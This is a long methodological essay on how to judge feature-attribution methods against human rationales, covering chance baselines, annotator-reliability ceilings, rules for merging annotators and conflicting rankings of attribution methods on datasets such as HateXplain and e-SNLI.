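In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate the quality of a teacher's feedback in a 15-minute lesson segment on a scale from 1 to 7. They used SHAP to find the ten sentences that most influenced smaller models trained for the task. They also asked nine large language models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to list the ten most influential sentences. Over 1,230 segments, the mean IoU between the SHAP and Llama selections was 0.081, and the researchers describe the agreement between SHAP and the language models as consistently low. Although no humans marked sentences, the same question arises as with human rationales, which is whether the overlap is greater than chance would produce.

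An IoU of 0.081 corresponds to about 1.5 shared sentences out of ten. Two random selections of ten sentences from a segment of n share 100/n on average, which is also about 1.5 when n is 67. If segments were typically that long, SHAP and Llama would agree no more than two random selections do.

The paper gives no average number of sentences, but other figures make 67 very unlikely. Demszky and Hill, whose transcripts the study used, report an average of 350 speaking turns and 5,733 words per lesson. Dividing the 1,660 lessons into the study's 6,005 segments gives about 97 turns and 1,585 words per segment. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Using Language Models to Measure Instruction Quality* (2024) reports a similar figure for the same lessons, an average of 751 words per 7.5-minute segment, or about 1,500 per 15 minutes.

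If a segment had only 67 sentences, they would average 24 words each, and there would be fewer sentences than turns. That is hard to believe when a typical classroom sentence is "So what is 12 divided by 2?" At ten words per sentence, a segment would have about 160 sentences, which fits Bueno and colleagues' statement that 90% of segments have no more than 263.

| Sentences in the segment | Shared by chance | Mean IoU by chance |
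|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1.5 | 0.084 |
| 97 (one per turn) | 1.0 | 0.057 |
| 160 | 0.6 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.027 |

The observed 0.081 is therefore more than twice the chance level for a 160-sentence segment, but two corrections narrow the gap. Seventeen segments had too few sentences to allow a real choice. If both sides selected every sentence in those segments, their IoU was 1, and excluding them lowers the mean to about 0.068. Segments also vary in length, and selections overlap more by chance in short ones. If half the segments had 80 sentences and half had 240, the average would still be 160, but the chance IoU would rise from 0.034 to 0.046.

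A shared preference for teachers' sentences explains almost none of the remaining overlap. Teachers spoke 70% of all sentences, 74% of those SHAP selected, and 80% of those the language models selected. Preferences of that size raise the expected overlap by only about 2%.

SHAP and Llama therefore probably agree slightly more than chance, by about half a sentence in ten. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference. The standard error of the mean IoU is about 0.004 if the segments are independent, and the difference would remain even if that error were doubled to allow for segments from the same lesson or teacher. The uncertain sentence counts are a bigger concern. Shuffling the selections within each segment, ideally among sentences matched for length and position, would show whether the agreement exceeds chance. The study did use random sentences of matched length as a baseline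 for a different test. In that test, deleting sentences that SHAP ranked highly changed one BERT model's score four times as much as deleting random ones (0.033 against 0.008 per sentence).

Even a precise overlap would be hard to attribute to the explanation methods alone, because SHAP was explaining smaller models, not the ones that listed their own sentences. The smaller models had also learned little about feedback. Their average error was between 0.96 and 1.00 points, no better than the 0.96 from giving every segment the same middling score.

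## The highest score that annotator disagreement and unstable attributions allow

A baseline shows what an attribution could score without explaining anything. The best attainable score matters just as much, and it is rarely 1. If two people mark different words in the same text, no attribution can match them both, and many attributions also change from one run to the next. (Both limits come on top of the ties that keep tau and rho below 1.)

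### How well annotators agree

Papers from 2026 give two values of Krippendorff's alpha for the rationales in the hate-speech dataset HateXplain. *Learning to Explain* gives 0.46, citing Mathew and colleagues, who built the dataset. *LIME-LLM* repeats that value, but Muscato and colleagues give 0.49.

The 0.46 almost certainly measures agreement on the labels. Mathew and colleagues report it straight after explaining how three annotators classified each post, and they compare it with figures from earlier hate-speech datasets, at least one of which has no rationales. Muscato and colleagues report separate figures for labels (0.42) and rationales (0.49). The 0.49 is therefore the figure to use, although they don't explain how they calculated it or why their label figure differs from the original 0.46.

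Even 0.49 may be too high for scores calculated text by text. Muscato and colleagues report an average IoU between annotators of 0.35, apparently for HateXplain (the paper prints the name of its Portuguese dataset twice). That corresponds to an F1 of about 0.52 and, since annotators marked about 5.5 of 23 words, a kappa of only about 0.37. The gap between 0.49 and 0.37 could come from pooling the tokens of all posts, which can inflate alpha as it does kappa.

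Posts without any marks can have the same effect. *X-MuTeST* (2026), a hate-speech dataset in three languages, records every word of a non-hateful post as unmarked and reports substantial agreement by kappa. If the calculation included those posts, part of that agreement is about which posts are hateful rather than which words make them so.

For HateBRXplain, a dataset of Brazilian Instagram comments, Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.62 between two experts. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) extends that dataset and reports kappas from 0.61 to 0.81, but these measure agreement on the moral categories that annotators assigned, not the words they marked.

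The table adds figures from DeYoung and colleagues and from *Learning to Explain*. Only the first two rows compare people who separately marked the same texts.

| Dataset | Agreement | What the figure compares |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.49 (alpha) | Two or three crowd workers |
| HateBRXplain | 0.62 (alpha) | Two experts |
| BoolQ, questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.62 (kappa) | Each annotator with a majority that includes their own marks |
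| Film reviews | 0.71 (kappa) | As for BoolQ |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 (kappa) | As for BoolQ |
| CoS-E, commonsense questions | 0.62 (kappa) | The researchers' marks with the existing rationales |
| MultiRC, reading comprehension | 0.73 (kappa) | As for CoS-E |
| FEVER, fact-checking | 0.85 (kappa) | As for CoS-E, on 24 documents |
| SST-2, film-review sentences | 0.84 (alpha) | Two people checking the same machine-written rationales |
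| CoLA, ungrammatical sentences | 0.64 (alpha) | As for SST-2 |

Comparing each annotator with a majority that includes them inflates agreement considerably. If three annotators each mark 20% of the words at random, their average kappa with one another is zero, but their average kappa with their own majority is 0.39, because each of them helped to decide it. If all three e-SNLI annotators made the same decision on some share of the words and decided independently on the rest, a kappa of 0.74 with the majority would correspond to only about 0.53 between two annotators.

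The film reviews had two annotators each, so a word probably needed both marks to count as a majority choice. If so, each annotator marked every majority word by definition, which fits the reported recall of 0.99, and the precision of 0.69 is the share of one annotator's marks that the other also made. The F1 between the two annotators was therefore at most about 0.69, rather than the reported 0.80.

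The SST-2 figure has a different problem. The main text of *Learning to Explain* says that two people independently annotated the test sentences. According to its appendix, though, they checked rationales that a language model had written, for 195 of the SST-2 sentences and 51 of the CoLA ones. Both started from the same draft, so their marks would agree even if neither had thought hard about the sentence. If the draft marks 4 of 20 words and each checker deletes one of them at random, their kappa averages 0.71. An alpha of 0.84 means that the two people seldom made different corrections. They might not have chosen the same words unaided, so the figure can't serve as a ceiling.

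### Merging several annotators

Suppose a second and a third annotator mark the running example. The first annotator marked the words the model ranks 1st, 3rd, 7th and 12th. The second marks those ranked 1st, 3rd, 5th and 7th, and the third marks those ranked 1st, 2nd, 12th and 15th. The model's score then depends on how researchers merge the three sets. In this table, k is the number of words in the merged rationale.

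| Words kept | Number | Random F1 | Model's F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by all three | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Marked by a majority | 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Marked by anyone (the union) | 7 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

The union has at least as many words as the majority, so it raises prevalence and the score of a random selection. Kappa corrects for that, but it can still rise or fall because the union and the majority contain different words.

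A majority rule is ambiguous when there are two annotators. Muscato and colleagues average the marks and apply a threshold of 0.5, but a word that only one of two annotators marked averages exactly 0.5. The "majority" is therefore every word that either annotator marked if the program keeps such words, or only the words that both marked if it drops them. This ambiguity affects all of HateBRXplain and every HateXplain post with two sets of marks.

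Graded merging keeps the share of annotators who marked each word, so the word that all three chose gets 1 and the words that two chose get 0.67. It discards the least information, but F1 and kappa then require a threshold. Mathew and colleagues convert the averages with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. In the running example, a plain softmax would give half of the total weight to the 13 words that nobody marked. Because marked and unmarked words could end up with weights that are too close, they added an adjustable temperature that sharpens the contrast. Dividing the averages by a temperature of 0.2 before the softmax cuts the share of the unmarked words to 5%. A score against these weights therefore depends partly on the temperature, which is not derived from the annotations.

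No rule for merging annotations can make rationales complete if the annotators didn't intend them to be. If a review contains two phrases that would each justify the label and the instructions ask for a sufficient reason, two careful annotators may each mark a different phrase, with no overlap. Comprehensive rationales remove this source of disagreement, but they also mark a larger share of the words and include more borderline ones. A ceiling estimated from sufficient rationales shouldn't be applied to comprehensive ones, or vice versa.

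### Deriving a ceiling from reliability

Let T be the share of all possible annotators who would mark a given word. One annotator's mark is then T plus a personal deviation, which the theory treats as error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T, two annotators have only T in common, and the correlation between them is the reliability:

reliability = variance of T / variance of one annotator's marks

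A perfect predictor of T adds no error of its own, so its correlation with one annotator is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of the annotator's marks. This ratio equals the square root of the reliability. Alpha can be used as the reliability because alpha, kappa and Pearson's r are nearly equal when both sides mark the same number of words. For HateXplain, alpha is 0.49, so the highest expected correlation with one annotator is √0.49 = 0.70.

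Averaging annotators cancels some of the error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of j annotators, where r is the reliability of one:

reliability of the mean = j × r / (1 + (j − 1) × r)

For three annotators this is 1.47 / 1.98 = 0.74, so the ceiling rises to √0.74 = 0.86. Reaching 0.95 would take ten annotators. With HateBRXplain's alpha of 0.62, the ceiling is 0.79 for one expert and 0.87 for the mean of two.

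Spearman's correction for attenuation (1904) works in the other direction and estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error on either side:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(human reliability × attribution reliability)

If an attribution never changes between runs and correlates at 0.35 with single annotators whose reliability is 0.49, the correlation corrected for annotator disagreement is 0.35 / √0.49 = 0.50.

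### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation works for yes-or-no marks only because T is a share of annotators. If T were a true yes or no for each word, the errors would depend on it, because annotators can only miss a word that belongs to the rationale and can only wrongly add one that doesn't.

However, if T is a share, only a predictor that outputs graded scores can reach the ceiling. Suppose all annotators mark two of 20 words, half of them mark each of four others, and nobody marks the rest. Reliability is 0.69 and the ceiling is 0.83. A model that must select four words can do no better than choose the two agreed words and two of the disputed ones, which gives a correlation of 0.69 with one annotator. It is therefore unfair to compare that model's score with 0.83.

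The Spearman–Brown formula also describes the mean of several annotators, not their majority vote. In the same example, the mean of three annotators has a ceiling of 0.93, but their majority vote still has a ceiling of only 0.83. When people are evenly split on a word, a vote among three of them is as random as one person's mark, so majority voting helps least where annotators really disagree and most where they make occasional slips.

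Errors can also be related to each other. If every annotator follows a rule such as e-SNLI's ban on marking the premise of a neutral pair, the rule becomes part of T and raises reliability without improving anyone's reasons. A model trained on marks by the same annotators can learn their personal habits and so exceed the ceiling. The formulas apply to correlations, and to kappa when both sides choose the same number of words, but not to F1 or IoU.

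### One score, four verdicts

Many papers compare a model with people more directly, by measuring how well the annotators agree with each other. In the running example, the three pairs of annotators share three, two and one of their four words, for an average kappa of 0.375. The model's top four words include two of each annotator's words and two of the majority's, so its kappa is 0.375 in every case. Here is how that score compares with four yardsticks.

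| Yardstick | Kappa | Model's score as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect match | 1.00 | 38% |
| Annotators compared with their own majority | 0.69 | 55% |
| A perfect predictor of T, √0.375 | 0.61 | 61% |
| Annotators compared with each other | 0.375 | 100% |

The same attribution is poor by the top row and as good as a person by the bottom one. (Three annotators and one text are far too few to estimate reliability, so the figures only illustrate the method.)

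The bottom row is suitable for judging whether an attribution could pass for another annotator. A model can score higher than that without being superhuman, because a single annotator's marks contain personal error, and a model that predicts what most people would mark has less of it. The square root is better for estimating how much room for improvement remains, as long as its assumptions roughly hold. The second row is suitable for neither purpose, because the majority is computed from the annotators' marks but not the model's.

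Leaving each annotator out of the group they are compared with, and scoring the model against the same smaller groups, fixes the second row. With a reliability of 0.49, one annotator should correlate at about 0.57 with the mean of the other two. The model's correlation with the mean of all three isn't comparable with that number, because a mean of three contains less error than a mean of two.

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a more general comparison. They object to fixed thresholds such as 0.6 for subjective tasks, noting that judgements of online toxicity typically reach only 0.2 to 0.4. By that standard, 0.49 for hate-speech rationales is no sign of careless work. Their alternative is to have a second group annotate the same items and calculate three values: agreement within each group and agreement between them. Cross-kappa, the value between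 groups, pairs every annotation from one group with every annotation of the same item from the other. They then normalise it:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(kappa within group 1 × kappa within group 2)

If the second group perfectly replicates the first, cross-kappa is only as high as the agreement within each group, but normalised cross-kappa is 1. Wong and colleagues tested the measure on four million judgements of facial expressions, collected in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. On these data, normalised cross-kappa and Spearman's corrected correlation correlated at 0.99. Cross-kappa has the advantage of also handling categories and missing annotations.

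They compared groups of people, but repeated runs of an attribution method could serve as the second group. If annotators agree with each other at 0.49, the runs agree at 0.80 and the cross-kappa is 0.35, the normalised value is 0.35 / √(0.49 × 0.80) = 0.56. If the attribution never changes between runs, their agreement is 1 and the formula divides the cross-kappa by the square root of human reliability, as in the third row of the table.

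### Attributions that change between runs

If the annotators' reliability is 0.49, the highest expected correlation is 0.70 with perfectly reliable attributions, but 0.63 when the attributions' reliability is 0.80. Averaging attributions over five runs would raise it to 0.68. Whether to correct the score for unstable attributions depends on the claim. A user who sees the attribution from a single run also sees its random variation, so the uncorrected score better describes that user's experience.

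The least demanding check is to repeat the calculation on the same model. *XU-RS* traces a language model's uncertainty about a multiple-choice answer to words in the prompt. Its attribution method averages over randomly sampled reference prompts, so results vary with the sample. *XU-RS* requires repeated runs to produce similar rankings and similar top 20 tokens, and to agree on the most influential answer option for at least 80% of questions. The median difference in the share of attribution that each section of the prompt receives must be at most 0.02. For a Llama model, attributions from a single collection of 1,024 reference prompts failed the ranking checks, but the average over three collections passed. *XU-RS* acknowledges that some of the comparisons reused parts of that average, which makes passing easier.

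Stable rankings don't guarantee stable attribution values. In four test cases, *XU-RS* increased the number of samples and found a median rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new token rankings. But the attribution values differed by 16%, above the limit of 10%, and their sum was off by 0.065 from the quantity it should have explained, above the limit of 0.01. Such errors would barely affect average precision, but they might affect Pearson's r or scores that use a fixed threshold.

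Rerunning a method with one setting also doesn't show what another setting would give. In one test case, an eight-token clue received 2% of the attribution when the references were ordinary training prompts, and 53% when the reference was the same prompt without the clue. Both calculations passed their numerical checks, and neither is wrong, because they compare the prompt with different references. But a person who had marked the clue would agree with only the second.

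An average over many texts can hide variation in the individual explanations a user sees. *LIME-LLM* reports an AUROC of 0.510 ± 0.003 for ordinary LIME on 50 SST-2 sentences, with the interval taken over 30 random seeds. If that is a 95% interval for the mean over seeds, and the AUROC averages independent sentence scores, a typical sentence's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

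Retraining changes the model itself as well as the attribution method's random sample. Two copies of a model can reach the same accuracy by relying on different words, and a faithful attribution should then differ between them. Researchers should not treat that difference as error if their claim concerns one particular model. If the claim concerns a way of training models, they need several copies and should report the spread of their scores. Muscato and colleagues used one fixed seed, which makes their results reproducible but leaves the spread unknown. Kamp and colleagues trained ten copies but kept only one, so the spread of their agreement scores is also unknown.

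### When disagreement is not error

Every ceiling so far is calculated as if disagreement between annotators were noise around a shared answer. Muscato and colleagues reject this assumption for subjective tasks, where people's backgrounds and values affect what they find offensive and why. One post in their paper shows how a different reading leads to different marks. Two annotators labelled it hate speech, and their marked words have an IoU of 0.83. The third labelled it merely offensive and also marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". The third annotator's marks have IoUs of 0.56 and 0.44 with those of the other two.

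*Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) provides the best-known evidence of differences between groups. After exclusions, its analysis covered 744 annotators, balanced across two age groups (below 36 and above 37) and three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and White). The annotators labelled texts from two sentiment datasets and CoS-E, then marked the words that supported the label they had chosen. The paper compared rationales only on texts that all six groups had labelled the same way.

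Young Black annotators matched the other groups least on the sentiment datasets, and White annotators matched the others most. The study also compared the groups with 16 models. On the sentiment datasets, the models' attributions generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for White annotators on SST-2.

These results show that people who agree on a label can differ systematically in their reasons, but they don't show by how much. Each text had only one annotator per group, so agreement between groups can't be compared with agreement within them, as cross-kappa would require. The scores also aren't corrected for chance. Annotators marked about 30% of the words, so a random selection of similar length would have a token F1 of nearly 0.30, and the models averaged 0.29 with one of the two attribution methods. The average gap between the best-matched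 and worst-matched groups was 0.054. If one group marks 35% of the words and another 30%, random selections matching each group's length would alone produce a gap of about 0.05.

If such differences are real, a single ceiling can mislead. Suppose annotators agree at 0.60 within each of two equally large groups and at 0.30 between them. Pooling everyone gives a reliability of about 0.45 and a ceiling of 0.67. A model that perfectly predicts the first group's shared reasons would correlate at 0.77 with its members and at 0.39 with members of the second group, an average of 0.58. The model has reached the limit for the first group and predicts the second group's reasons poorly, but comparing its average with 0.67 makes it seem to fall slightly short for everyone. Researchers who know each annotator's group should report a separate score and ceiling for each group.

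Some disagreement is still plain error. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) examined 597 HateXplain test posts whose labels differed from the predictions of the paper's model. Two researchers judged 335 of these labels problematic, which is 17% of the whole test set. Because they reviewed only these posts, and judged labels rather than rationales, the figure doesn't estimate how often people mark the wrong words.

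Training annotators further cannot show whether their disagreement comes from noise or from lasting differences between them. *X-MuTeST* held extra guidance sessions and had its annotators mark the data again, which raised agreement, but the sessions may have either corrected mistakes or taught everyone the same convention. A better test is to have the same people mark the same texts again some weeks later, without further guidance. If they match their own earlier marks at 0.80 but match each other at 0.49, much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences. If they match their own earlier marks at only 0.50, nearly all of it is noise, and the ceiling from reliability is the right one to use.

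## Ranking attribution methods by agreement with people

Researchers often measure agreement with human rationales to choose between attribution methods, but the published rankings conflict. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) concluded that gradient methods performed best overall. *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) found that only two methods gave faithful explanations that matched human expectations, and called the output of gradient methods inconsistent. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) describes these conclusions as fundamentally opposed.

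### Why the rankings conflict

The two studies evaluated somewhat different things. Atanasova and colleagues tested five properties: agreement with human rationales, faithfulness, how well the scores indicate the model's confidence, whether similar models get similar explanations, and whether similar texts do. A gradient method could therefore rank best overall without agreeing most with people.

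The tasks and models differed too. Attanasio and colleagues studied misogyny detection with Transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. Atanasova and colleagues used BERT and two older kinds of network on e-SNLI, full film reviews and tweets. They measured agreement with people using mean average precision, which needs no cut-off, but its chance level differs greatly between these datasets. The last column shows this chance level, calculated by applying the formula for a random order to the average text.

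| Dataset | Tokens per text | Marked tokens | Average precision of a random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 27.4 | 5.3 | about 0.28 |
| Film reviews | 834.9 | 56.2 | about 0.07 |
| Tweets | 20.5 | 10.0 | about 0.56 |

A score of 0.50 would be excellent on the film reviews and worse than random on the tweets.

Atanasova and colleagues also computed attributions for the correct label, even when the model had predicted another one. That makes sense for a comparison with annotators, who were explaining the correct label. But computing attributions for the predicted label will give different scores, especially for weak models, which make more mistakes.

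The treatment of signs alone could produce the whole conflict. In Zaman and Belinkov's comparison, Input × Gradient scored below two perturbation methods, LIME and occlusion, when it kept the sign and above both when it dropped it. The same model and texts could therefore support either conclusion.

Studies can also differ in where the human standard comes from. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) tests models that predict the next word, a task that lacks marked rationales, so it derives a standard from grammar. When the model predicts a singular verb, the singular nouns before it should get high scores. A method that is good at finding the subject of a verb may not be good at finding the insult in a hateful post. The paper also shows that results from small models don't necessarily carry over to large ones, so a sound ranking may no longer hold when the models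 change.

### Methods have favorite words

"Gradient methods" may be too broad a category to rank. Kamp and colleagues applied six methods to the same DistilBERT model and e-SNLI data as in their 2023 study, and counted the kinds of words in each method's top 4. The methods fell into two groups. Plain gradients, LIME and a version of SHAP gave their highest scores to much the same kinds of words as people chose. The top words from Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and a combination of the two were of different kinds, and about 10% of them were punctuation. Of 36 statistical comparisons between the groups, 25 showed a significant difference, while none of the comparisons within the groups did.

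Gradient methods appear in both groups, so a study could find that they match people well if it tests plain gradients, or poorly if it tests Integrated Gradients.

The preference for punctuation probably comes from the methods rather than the model. Nearly every e-SNLI item contains two sentences that end in full stops, regardless of label, so full stops don't help predict the label. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may detect roughly where the important words are without identifying them exactly.

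Their analysis of short noun phrases, such as "the ships", supports this idea. They took 1,963 phrases that several methods had partly selected, each made of a determiner (a word like "the" or "a") and a noun. Plain gradients selected the noun in 99% of them. Gradient × Input selected the determiner in almost half of those cases. People rarely have a reason to mark "the", so Gradient × Input loses points even when it selects a word from the right phrase.

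Suppose the two unmarked words in the running example's top 4 are determiners, each directly before one of the marked nouns missing from the top 4. Token F1 is 0.50. If researchers count phrases instead, the top 4 matches all four marked phrases, and F1 is 1.

However, counting phrases also makes chance agreement more likely. With dynamic k, Kamp and colleagues found an average agreement between methods of 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. When they shuffled each method's own scores and applied dynamic k to the result, the baselines averaged about 0.58 and 0.66, so agreement was only about 0.03 above chance for both. Their other random baselines give larger margins, 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for phrases, but those baselines select as many words as a fixed top 4, which is fewer than dynamic k selects.

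A fairer way to rank methods with different preferences is to compare each one with its own baseline, which researchers can get by shuffling its scores among words of the same class, as in the permutation test described earlier. Suppose method A has an F1 of 0.50 and a shuffled F1 of 0.40, while method B has 0.42 and 0.22. After the same correction as kappa, A scores 0.17 and B scores 0.26, so B ranks higher despite its lower raw F1. The corrected score is better for finding which method picks the right nouns, but raw F1 is still the right number for choosing highlights that look sensible to users, because they benefit from a preference for nouns whatever its source.

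### A ranking that reverses with the measure

Muscato and colleagues compared differently trained models rather than attribution methods, but their results show how much a ranking can depend on the measure. They trained BERT on HateXplain and a Portuguese version of BERT on about 7,000 comments in HateBRXplain, using two approaches that learn from human rationales. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) trains a model to predict the label and match its attention to the human marks at the same time. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) trains a model first to predict marks that the researchers have hidden, then to predict the label. In both cases, attention weights serve as the attribution.

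They also trained some models with the majority's marks, some with the union of all annotators' marks, some with randomly sampled tokens, and some with graded marks that record how many annotators chose each word. These are the main results for HateXplain, where the models had similar label accuracy, between 0.66 and 0.70.

| Training approach | Marks used in training | IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
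|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRP | Majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 |
| MRP | Union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 |
| MRP | Graded | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| SRA | Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 |
| SRA | Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 |
| SRA | Random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 |
| SRA | Graded | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 |

In the first two rows, the union model is far ahead on IoU-F1, slightly ahead on token F1 and far behind on AUPRC.

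The threshold in IoU-F1 can explain the first of these gaps. As an earlier example showed, a model whose overlap varies widely between texts can pass the threshold far more often than one whose overlap is always middling, even if their average token F1 is the same. (The paper's appendix defines IoU-F1 without a threshold, as 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). For a single text that is just token F1, so it can't be the formula behind scores as far apart as 0.141 and 0.504.)

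The union model's attention was also more evenly spread, with a Gini index of 0.52 against 0.63. This can change how many words pass a cut-off without changing their order, so it might affect IoU-F1 but not AUPRC.

The AUPRC of 0.239 is harder to explain. It is about equal to the share of words that people mark in HateXplain, so the ranking seems no better than random, yet the same model has a respectable token F1. In a typical post, people mark 5 of 23 words. A selection with a token F1 of 0.53 would then have an average precision of at least 0.24. To get that low, the model would have to select 14 words, include all five marked ones, and rank those five below the other nine, which seems unlikely to have happened in post after post.

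A more likely explanation is that the two scores compare different things. Muscato and colleagues calculate token F1 from yes-or-no marks but describe AUPRC as a comparison with graded marks. A precision-recall curve normally requires yes-or-no marks, so AUPRC also depends on how the program converts the graded ones. Recalculating every score from one set of attention weights and one set of marks would show whether the reversal is real.

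The conflict extends beyond this pair. Across the ten models the paper lists for HateXplain, IoU-F1 and AUPRC have a correlation of only 0.01, while token F1 and AUPRC correlate at 0.50. The model trained on random tokens has the highest IoU-F1 of the ten, which is strange for a measure of agreement with people. But it leads the SRA majority model by only 0.018, which could easily be luck with one training run per model.

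Some results hold across measures. The SRA model trained on graded marks ranks first on both token F1 and AUPRC. In Portuguese, the SRA model trained on majority marks ranks first on all three measures (0.716, 0.745 and 0.831).

That Portuguese result also limits the paper's main conclusion that the measures favor graded or merged marks. The English results partly support that conclusion, but the loss function (the quantity that training minimises) matters more than the marks. Changing the loss function while keeping graded marks lowers the SRA model's token F1 on HateXplain from 0.681 to 0.474. Switching from graded to majority marks lowers it only to 0.651.

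Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate one model's highlights on 40 posts, and the raters often disagreed. For one hateful post, the model highlighted eleven words, including "true", "if", "my" and "who", and four of the five raters rated these highlights 4 out of 5 for plausibility. People may accept highlights they would not have marked themselves, so using ratings could produce another ranking of attribution methods.

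### Treating each text as a rater

An average score can put one method first even if the order changes from text to text. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) check for this with a method from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They treat each input as a rater that ranks the attribution methods, then use Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the raters agree.

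Here is the calculation for three texts and three methods.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on text 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rank on text 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rank on text 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average rank | 1.33 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The squared difference between a method's ranks on two texts averages 1.11 across all methods and pairs of texts. For two ranks drawn at random from all nine in the table, the average is 1.50. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1.11/1.50 = 0.26. With many texts and no ties, alpha is almost exactly the average Spearman correlation between two texts' rankings.

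Tomsett and colleagues applied the test to measures of faithfulness, not human agreement. The main measure removes pixels from an image in order of attribution score and records how much the model's confidence falls. They used one model, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the model. Alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, depending on the measure and its settings. Tomsett and colleagues note that values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable.

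The ranking also depended on the order in which pixels were removed. SHAP and Gradient × Input did best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important pixels were removed first, Gradient × Input came last, SHAP came third of the five, and the edge detector was among the best.

A benchmark's overall ranking can be reliable even when alpha is low, although a low alpha is often taken to mean that it isn't. The Spearman–Brown formula, used earlier for the reliability of an average over several annotators, also applies to an average over texts. With an alpha of 0.10, the average ranking over 100 texts has a reliability of 0.92. Even an alpha of 0.04 gives more than 0.99 with 10,000 images. The average order would then be nearly the same on another large sample of the same kind, but it would be a poor guide to which method is best for the next image. Alpha therefore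 matters to a user with a single text, while a researcher who wants the best method on average needs a confidence interval.

A high alpha can also mislead. Adding the edge detector to the comparison raised the highest alpha from 0.37 to 0.48 because the detector usually held the same place in the ranking. Any baseline that consistently ranks below the other methods will also raise alpha, so researchers should calculate alpha without such baselines.

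*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) later extended the test to 14 methods and eight datasets and found mostly low values of alpha. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (Gomez and Mouchère, 2023) showed that alpha also depends on how researchers train the model. Faithfulness tests hide parts of an image, and ordinary models have not seen such images in training. Training on partly hidden images, with a loss function that discourages overconfidence, raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for one measure on pictures of cars, but lowered it from 0.53 to 0.42 for another.

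Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, came closest to testing human agreement, because they compared attributions with a location fixed in advance. They made mosaics of four photographs, two of which showed the target class, and measured how much of the attribution fell on those two. Alpha ranged from 0.14 to 0.98. For precision, the share of positive attribution that fell on the two target photographs, alpha for the larger of two models was 0.88 when the classes were cats and sports cars but 0.25 when they were two similar breeds of dog.

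The 0.98 also came from the dog mosaics, but for recall, which compares the positive and negative attribution on the correct photographs. Some methods rarely give negative scores, so they get high recall on almost any image. This probably explains why the methods kept the same order from image to image, rather than any difference in how well they distinguished the breeds. In text, a tendency to give nouns high scores could produce the same kind of consistency.

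To apply the test to human agreement, researchers score every method on every text, rank the methods within each text, and calculate alpha from the ranks. Average precision is a better score for this ranking than F1, which produces too many ties. If a person marks four words in a text and k is 4, F1 can take only five values, so at least two of six methods must tie on that text.

If several people marked each text, researchers can also rank the methods separately for each annotator. If the order varies as much between annotators of the same text as between texts, disagreement about the marks probably explains the low alpha. If the order is the same for all annotators of a text but differs between texts, some methods match people better on some texts than on others.

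### Steps for a defensible comparison

Before seeing any results, researchers should choose the main measure, k, the treatment of signs, the label to explain, and the rule for merging annotators. As the Input × Gradient scores show, a choice made afterwards can determine which method ranks first. They should base these choices on the purpose of the comparison.

Every method should explain the same model on the same texts, so that researchers can compute the difference between two methods' scores on each text. Some texts are hard for every method, and subtraction removes much of that shared variation. Suppose two methods differ by 0.04 on average over 200 texts, each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the scores correlate at 0.6 across texts. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.09 if researchers ignore the pairing, but from 0.01 to 0.07 if they use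 paired differences, which excludes zero. Resampling whole texts gives a paired interval without assuming a normal distribution.

An average difference doesn't show how often one method beats another, so Gevaert and colleagues also report the share of inputs on which one does better. They compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs for most measures, but worse on most images of handwritten digits. A method that does better on 55% of texts may not be worth several times the computation.

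Comparing more methods raises the chance of a false positive. Six methods make 15 pairs, and even if all six are equally good, the chance that at least one pair differs significantly at the 5% level is roughly one in three. Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values, keeps that chance at or below 5%.

The next step is to check whether the order of the methods stays the same under other reasonable measures and cut-offs. We compare the attribution in the running example with a second one that ranks the four marked words 2nd, 4th, 5th and 6th.

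| Measure | Marked words at 1, 3, 7, 12 | Marked words at 2, 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| F1, top 1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| F1, top 3 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| F1, top 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1, top 7 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Average precision | 0.61 | 0.57 |
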